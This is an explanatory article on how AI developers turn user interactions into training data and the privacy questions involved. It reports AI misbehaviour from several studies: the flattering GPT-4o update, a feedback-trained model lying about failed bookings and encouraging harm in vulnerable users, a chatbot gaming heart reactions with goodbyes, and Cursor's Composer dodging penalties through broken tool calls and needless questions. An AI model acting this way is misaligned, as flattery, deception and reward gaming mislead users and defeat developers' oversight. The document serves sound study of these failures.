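# Which user interactions AI companies train on, and who decides

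## What a deployed AI system records and how it becomes training data

Companies that run AI systems keep records of how people use them. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the record includes what a person types and the answers they get. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version) lists prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, data from connected services, the features a person uses, the actions they take, and when they submit feedback on an answer. A coding assistant may log which suggestions a programmer keeps, and a hospital system may log which alerts a doctor dismisses.

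Interaction data is everything a deployed system records about its use, including prompts, answers, files, ratings, edits, retries and overrides. A retry is a request for a new answer to the same prompt, made by pressing a button or rewording it. An override is a person's decision to act against a system's recommendation or to take over from it, such as when a driver grabs the wheel.

AI companies use some interaction data to train their models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the code that applies them. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that some outputs become more probable and others less. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text (pre-training) and then shape its behaviour with smaller, more selective data (post-training). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information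 that users provide as a source of training data, along with the public internet and material from partners. Ratings and edits matter mostly in post-training, because they record a judgment on a particular answer, which raw text lacks.

### Feedback given and feedback inferred

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from the user's behaviour, such as keeping, editing or abandoning an answer.

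Users often give feedback on an answer without meaning to. A user who types "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" just wants the label, but the request also shows that the answer left it out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat such messages as implicit feedback. Their scheme has one positive class, praise, and four negative ones: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. They annotated 109 real conversations, labelling every user message after the first. In the later turns of longer conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. So developers who want judgments on answers already have many in their logs.

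### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the company that trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use for its staff, customers or patients, and the user is the person who interacts with it. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinctions. Its definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, call the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has a system built for it and sells it under its own name. They exclude from "deployer" anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional purpose. So when a nurse asks a chatbot about a rash through a hospital's account, the hospital is the deployer, but when someone asks the same thing at home for themselves, there is no deployer between them and the developer.

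That difference often determines who decides whether a conversation can be used for training. According to the business-customer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on these customers' inputs or outputs by default, but it may train on a chat if one of the customer's staff sends feedback on it through the thumbs button. The owner of a team or enterprise account can remove that button for everyone. OpenAI gives organisations that build on its models a similar setting. Their staff see a thumbs-down button in OpenAI's testing tool only if the organisation has enabled it. Clicking the button brings up an offer to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

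Many records also contain somebody with no role in the arrangement at all, namely the person the user is writing about.

### Three routes into training

An edited answer can serve as a target for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples that each pair a prompt with an answer worth imitating. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given everything before it. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mask the earlier turns of a conversation from the calculation, so the model learns to write the answer and not the prompt.

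When a user has rewritten a draft, the rewritten version is an obvious training target, because the user needed the text for their own purpose and had every reason to get it right. However, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may improve a draft only partway, and a model that imitates the result learns to leave the same flaws in place.

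**Two answers as a preference pair.** A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a record of which was preferred. Neither answer has to be good. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is often only the better of what was on offer, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. To learn from such pairs, developers commonly suppose that every answer A has a hidden score r(A), and that the scores govern people's choices like this:

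P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1. Here x is A's score minus B's, so the further A's score is above B's, the more likely a person is to choose A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability never reaches 100%, which allows for misclicks and for disagreement between people. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, and a score of 4 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

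Nobody can observe these scores, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to estimate them. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across all the recorded pairs, which pushes the model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. A click that contradicts the model's scores by a wide margin changes the model much more than a click that agrees with them by a wide margin, which has almost no effect.

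Direct Preference Optimization, which Misra and colleagues apply to edits, does not need a reward model. It uses the language model itself to score an answer. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

**A score as a reward signal.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward signal, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The number can come straight from the record, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. It can also come from a reward model trained on preference pairs, so that some users' judgments help score answers no user has seen. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a model trained hard to raise a flawed score tends to exploit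 the flaws. Thumbs ratings contributed to the reward used to train the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Misra and colleagues point out that a user's edit to a model's draft can be used for training in three ways. The model can learn to imitate the edited text. The original draft and the edited text can form a preference pair. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing, which they measure as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text.

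A user's follow-up message can also provide a training signal, without any rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reruns the model with the user's next message added to the prompt and checks, token by token, whether the model's earlier answer has become more or less probable. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for YES or NO, receives a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the surplus words become less probable, and the size of the drop determines how strongly training discourages each one.

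### Other uses of the same record

A company can store a conversation, and even use it to improve its service, without doing any of the above.

Personal memory is the use that people most easily confuse with training. The system saves notes about one user and supplies them to the model in that user's later chats, without changing the model's parameters or anyone else's answers. OpenAI stores these notes separately from chats, so deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it. OpenAI may also use saved memories to improve its models if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on.

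Evaluation means testing a model, and the tests can use real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with account identifiers and identifiable information removed. OpenAI takes a past conversation, deletes the older model's answer, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts how often the new answers show some unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. Its forecasts of how often such behaviour would appear after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The replay does not itself change the model's parameters, though OpenAI used the findings to help decide on fixes and releases. It replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, so a person who refuses training is also left out of this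 kind of safety test. Preference data can also be used for either training or evaluation. Lambert notes that when an application shows two answers side by side, the company may train on the user's choice or may only be comparing two models.

Safety classifiers, which are models that flag forbidden uses, are a harder case because building them is also training, though of a different model. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists a safety flag as a ground for using a chat, separate from the user's choice to allow training. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules of use. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years, the classifiers' scores for up to seven, and feedback for five.

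The mildest use of these records is for product statistics, such as how many people retry, which features they open, and where they give up. Managers read the totals and change the product. If people constantly press the retry button, for example, the company may redesign the page without using the data to train a model.

### One email, five training examples

In an invented example, Ruth has a personal account with a chatbot whose developer may train on her chats. She asks it to write an email telling her manager, Mr Dyer, that she cannot work on Saturday. To help it get the tone right, she explains that her father has started chemotherapy and she is driving him to hospital. The first draft is long and stiff, so she presses the retry button. The second is better, but it mentions the chemotherapy and ends with a grovelling apology. In the chatbot's editing window, she deletes the mention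 and the apology and adds that her colleague Colin will take the shift. Then she clicks thumbs-up and sends the email.

| What Ruth did | Training example it can yield | Meant as feedback? | Private detail that travels with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed retry | Preference pair: second draft over first | No, she wanted another draft | Her father's illness, in the prompt and the second draft |
| Edited the draft | Target to imitate: the edited email | No, she was fixing her email | Mr Dyer's and Colin's names in the target, the illness in the prompt |
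| Edited the draft | Preference pair: edited email over second draft | No | The illness again, now in the rejected draft |
| Edited the draft | Reward signal: the amount of editing, as a cost | No | The prompt and second draft that the cost belongs to |
| Clicked thumbs-up | Reward signal: a high score for the second draft | Yes | Possibly the whole conversation, including earlier questions |

The thumbs-up is the only one of the five that Ruth meant as feedback, and it is the hardest to interpret. She may have been praising the second draft, her own improved version, or the fact that the job was done. If the developer attaches the click to the second draft, the apology she deleted gets a high score along with the rest of it. Her edit is a far more exact signal, but the developer has it only because she worked in the chatbot's window. If she had pasted the draft into her mail program and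 fixed it there, the log would look as if she had been satisfied with the second draft and changed nothing.

The retry pair, too, relies on a guess that she asked again because the first draft was worse. People also press the button to see other versions.

Whether a model learns to write a private detail depends on where the detail appears in the training example. In the fine-tuning example, the model learns to write the two names because they are in the target, but not the father's illness, which is in the prompt and is only read as context. OpenAI says its models do not retain copies of their training data, but it also removes duplicates "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", so it does not treat the risk as zero. In the second preference pair, Ruth's edit kept the diagnosis from her manager, but the record of that edit gives the developer the diagnosis, marked as text she removed.

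Clicking a rating button may also send the company the most data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating can make the entire conversation available for training even when the user has opted out. Anthropic likewise stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. If Ruth had asked about the side effects of her father's drugs earlier in the same chat, that question would be included too. Unlinking her account removes her email address from the file, but the text still mentions her father, Colin and Mr Dyer. This is the usual limit of de-identification, the removal or masking of details that point to a person.

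### Five questions to put to any record

Ruth's email is not very important, but the same questions it raises apply to a programmer's code, an alert a doctor dismisses and a driver's hand on the wheel.

Ruth's dislike of the apology could reflect her taste, a fact about Mr Dyer, or a fault that any reader would object to, and only the last is a lesson for every user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort critical feedback from real conversations by whether it was relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the cases as relevant to everyone, and a human reviewer marked 86.1% of a sample of its classifications correct. Their example of feedback specific to one user is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Praise can mislead as well. In one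 of the two collections of chats that Liu and colleagues studied, the prompts behind praised answers were of lower quality than average, and many came from people encouraging the model to break its own safety rules. In the other collection, praise tended to follow good, demanding prompts.

Anyone with an account can falsify feedback by rating a bad answer highly, and the click looks the same as an honest one. A false edit takes more effort, but it lets the person choose the exact words that a model may later imitate.

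The record contains data about Ruth, her father, Colin and Mr Dyer, but only Ruth accepted the developer's terms. If she had written the email on a work account, her employer might have decided whether it could be used for training. OpenAI also warns that the administrators of a business account may be able to read what its members type.

Opting out of training at OpenAI applies only to new conversations. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions that include material it has already de-identified and separated from the account for model improvement. Deleting a chat also doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it.

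## Thumbs ratings: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI attributed the update's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of truth or the user's interest, partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

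The company published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained how it had trained the update and why it had released it even though some of its testers were uneasy.

### Several rewards in one score

OpenAI uses many reward signals at once. Some score whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so the developer has to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

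R(answer) = w₁r₁(answer) + w₂r₂(answer) + …

OpenAI's accounts don't give the formula or weights it used to combine the signals, but invented numbers show how adding a signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer about the cereal cafe 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by 0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w. At a weight of 0.3, it leads by 0.06. At 0.375 the two answers tie, and above that the flattering answer scores higher.

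Now suppose that another change in the same update reduces the frank answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.3 to 0.2. With either this change or the thumbs weight of 0.3 alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.01, and training starts to make flattery more probable.

OpenAI's update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One of them was an additional reward signal based on thumbs ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A week after the release, it called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". To measure how much each one contributed, OpenAI would have had to retrain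 the model with one change left out at a time, and neither account mentions such a test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded more bluntly that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first account, OpenAI described the ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it said this update had added them to the reward. In a blog entry on the second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI's two descriptions could both be true if earlier models had learned from the ratings in some other way.

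OpenAI had trained on users' approval before. According to the *Wall Street Journal* story *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), ChatGPT was asking users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little in science or reasoning, but people liked them, and engineers kept using the method after some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

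### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on stored test questions and asks experienced staff to chat with it, which the company calls a "vibe check". It then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old model's.

The stored tests of the April update generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so managers had to weigh the good test results against the team's impression. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

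The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. Its measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to test the result, so a model could have passed by becoming more flattering instead of more helpful.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's account understates what its staff knew.

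The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every chat. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process, promising to treat bad behaviour, including personality problems, as a reason to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations with each update. The changes did not include ending the use of thumbs ratings. In August, the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had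 "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

### Who rates, and what they are rating

Very few users rate the answers they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 98% of their conversations contained no rating. The paper attributes this to people having little reason to interrupt their work. On Meta's chatbot, users can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, and about 0.1% of answers get one.

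In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. A reward based on those ratings therefore probably gives heavy users' approval more weight than their share of users justifies. This matters because heavy users may also be the ones flattery harms most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that the chatbot caused those outcomes.

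People also tend to rate when they feel strongly. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for cooking and home repairs, and the scores cluster at 1 and 5. Users who finished their task gave an average of 4.17, and those who never started one gave 3.05, so the ratings partly reflected how the job had gone. Annotators, who applied stricter criteria, gave an average of 2.7.

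A rating records approval when the user clicks, before they learn whether the advice was good. The clearest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over a personal decision, for instance by scripting every message to a romantic partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than chats overall.

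A smaller group of chats showed signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-ups fell well below average when users had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. That makes sense, since people who have been misled usually don't know it. This suggests that ratings are least reliable when the user can't see the mistake, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate are not typical of all Claude users.

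### What happens when a model trains on approval

Researchers had described the danger before OpenAI's update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The four settings were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

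The model was almost entirely well behaved at first but became harmful within a few rounds. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded good news. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted such encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful responses and described those users to the model as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated the other 98% properly.

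Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong with the trained models.

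The study is old and used a small model, and all the ratings came from simulated users. The researchers concede that these users are not realistic in every setting, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the effect. Their 2% result supports this, as long as the model can tell from a conversation who those users are.

Meta ran a similar experiment on real people, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer from Meta's chatbot would get a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and gave each version at least a million live prompts.

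| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers (approximate) | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The strongest version gained 280 hearts per million answers, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, as measured by a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Both versions trained on hearts also scored lower on safety. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

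People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training the model to earn hearts therefore taught it to say goodbye. The heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the strongest one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Developers call this reward hacking, which means the model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

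Training can also magnify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically, defining sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed in the prompt. One method it covers is best-of-N, which has a model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are flattering and that the reward always ranks flattery first. With N = 1, 10% of the chosen answers are flattering. With N = 4, the value Han and colleagues used in training, the figure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and with N = 16 it is 81%. Real rewards are less one-sided, but a small preference for flattery in the ratings still matters more as a developer optimises harder.

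Another reward signal can offset a fault that thumbs ratings encourage only if it penalises that fault. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed how often the answers took over the user's judgment. So a primary signal that rewards honesty in general may do little to offset a thumbs signal that encourages this fault.

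### Whether ratings belong in the reward

Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the company's second account but wrote that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two claims are compatible, because OpenAI's example is about noticing disapproval rather than rewarding approval, which is what worries Lowe.

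The April case alone doesn't prove that developers should exclude ratings, because OpenAI changed too many things at once. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI had restored, an update from late March. If the thumbs reward first appeared in the April update, it can't have caused the flattery in the March version. OpenAI's training on choices between two answers is a plausible cause, and a ban on thumbs data would not have ended that training.

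Lowering the weight is easier to defend, and Meta's results partly support it. At 0.1 the chatbot lost far less helpfulness than at 0.3 and didn't start repeating goodbyes. However, "bye" still became almost three times as common, and the gain in hearts could plausibly have been as small as 7 per million answers. Averages like these are also a poor measure of harm to a small number of users. If a model flatters only the few users who reward it for flattery, as in the simulations, its average scores may look fine at any weight.

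A developer could also keep ratings out of the reward and use them only to find faults. Staff would read a sample of the chats with thumbs-downs, work out what went wrong, and write tests or training examples to address it. They would have to check each complaint, because users also dislike correct refusals. Han and colleagues found this bias in their heart data and could not filter it out. A bigger problem is that thumbs-downs won't reveal harms that users enjoy. To find those, staff would also have to read chats with thumbs-ups, especially emotional ones, and judge them by some standard other than whether the user was pleased.

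The last of the three options fits the evidence best. It keeps the information in a thumbs-down without rewarding the model for being liked. It would not be enough on its own, because a company that picks its releases by A/B test still favours whatever users approve of, even if it never trains on ratings. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI proposed, doesn't obviously solve this either. The April update did well on daily return rates, and people may keep coming back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

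OpenAI has commercial reasons to train on user ratings. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In a memo reported that December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings, according to Schechner and colleagues. They write that Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst of the side effects. A person who worked on GPT-4o told them that training on these signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

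## Kept and rejected code: how Cursor trains on its users

Cursor is an AI code editor whose maker trains models on what programmers do with the code those models write. A programmer has to react to a suggestion somehow, even if only by typing on, so almost every suggestion yields implicit feedback without a rating. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its best-documented training methods predate the name change.

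### Tab: suggestions accepted or ignored

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, guesses what the programmer is about to write and displays a suggestion, which the programmer can insert by pressing the Tab key. RLinf, which built its own version of Cursor's method, reports in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses each acceptance or rejection directly in reinforcement learning, without needing a separate reward model.

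The model also has to learn when to show nothing. Invented rewards make the trade-off clear. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance averages -0.15, so training pushes the model to withhold the second one. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. If the two were equal in size, the threshold would be 50%. With no penalty, training would never favor withholding a suggestion. Whoever sets the reward and the penalty therefore decides how often the editor interrupts people.

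Whoever builds the training system also chooses what counts as a rejection. RLinf's version records one if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it may record a rejection when someone is just reading the suggestion carefully. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because a programmer can insert a suggestion to see how it looks and then delete it.

An AI judge scored the suggestions from RLinf's version because there weren't enough real users to test it. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, ahead of a model from the same family about twenty times its size. This is evidence that the training method can raise a score, but the test didn't show whether a score based on programmers' keystrokes is a good one to raise. In their later account of live training, Cursor's engineers give no figures for Tab and write only that the technique was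 "highly effective".

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that takes an instruction such as "fix this bug" and reads files, edits them and runs commands. Most of its training doesn't involve customers. Cursor took an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

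An imitation session can reproduce the programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. That is the reason Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* for also training on live use. Their cycle goes like this:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to people who use Auto, the setting that lets the editor choose the model.
2. The editor logs how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
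3. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals. It hasn't published the formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.
4. The training program works out how to adjust all the model's parameters and applies the changes.
5. The new version goes through regression tests, which check that it hasn't become worse at things the old version could do. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
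6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model being trained, which researchers call on-policy data. Suppose last week's version asked too few questions before starting work, and training on users' reactions made it ask more. If training continues on last week's logs, it will keep increasing the number of questions even after the model asks enough. Fresh logs would include complaints from users who are now asked too many. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old answers that the new model is more likely to write than the old one was, but a few such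 answers can then dominate the calculation.

Live data is also noisier than simulated data. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times, and the program can compare the attempts. A real programmer asks once and sees one result, so a bad outcome may reflect a bad answer or just a hard request. Cursor therefore needs very large batches to average out the noise.

In an A/B test of the live training on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or starting rates, or explain how they identify a dissatisfied message. Chance is probably not the main worry, because a product with Cursor's traffic would quickly collect enough edits to detect the rise in edits kept. If half of all edits had survived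 before, detecting a relative rise of 2.28% would take about 15,000 edits in each group, or somewhat more because edits by one person resemble each other.

The figures are harder to interpret. Code can stay in a project because it works, because nobody has read it, or because the programmer has abandoned the project. The measures may also overlap with the reward, which was the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025.

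### Two ways the model escaped a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, and their openness about them makes the post unusually useful.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which looked like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then began to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

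Discarding data could teach a model to make broken calls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a difficult task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and gets no score. Training therefore makes honest attempts at difficult tasks less probable. Because the probabilities of everything the model might write must add up to 1, broken calls become more probable, even though training never rewards them directly, and no penalty makes them less probable again.

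So the rule about which interactions to discard had become part of the reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. The same problem can arise whenever a developer drops examples because of something the model did, such as timing out, refusing, or writing an answer too long to process. Dropping examples because of who the user is can bias the sample, but it doesn't give the model a way to avoid penalties.

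The second fault looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually made asking another question score worse than attempting the edit. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

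This is the same reward calculation that Cursor used for Tab, its autocomplete model. A reward of zero for showing nothing works well in autocomplete, because programmers don't want a suggestion when the model is unsure. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, and a reward of zero doesn't penalize the agent for doing nothing.

A model can also raise the edit survival rate Cursor reported by avoiding hard requests. For example, a model might make one edit for each of 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 hard. If 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones survive, 80 edits survive in total. If the model instead answers every hard request with a question, it makes only 80 edits, and 72 survive. The survival rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the programmers get eight fewer working edits. Nothing suggests that this explains the result for Composer 1.5, but a survival rate is hard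 to interpret without the number of edits.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users who need working code are "less forgiving" than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training setup.

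Their own two cases give this limited support. Users who ran into the broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was throwing those examples away, so the annoyance could not correct the model. In the second case, staff caught the problem by watching the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a user complaint in either case.

Simulated training is also better defended than they suggest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes staff watching for odd behaviour there too. They found the model leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at times using only the terminal. They added rewards to correct such habits, along with penalties for things like writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor also tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question. In both kinds of training, people caught the cheating by looking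 at something other than the reward.

The argument is stronger for code than for conversation, because a programmer can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, while a flattering answer gives its reader no such sign. Meta's users, for instance, gave more hearts to a less helpful chatbot. But many faults in code are also hard to notice. A security hole may go undetected for months, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Waiting longer would show more about how good the code was, but by then the data would come from a version many cycles old.

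Jackson and colleagues write that increasing the reward improves the model by definition "if our reward truly captures what users want". Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture this. Real users help by leaving evidence that a simulation can't produce, such as an angry reply or a deleted function. Cursor still has to keep that evidence, count it correctly and look for what is missing from it. As agents take on tasks lasting hours, users will respond less often but will judge a finished piece of work, which Jackson and colleagues expect to be a clearer signal. But it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps caused a bad result.

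### What users and companies can withhold

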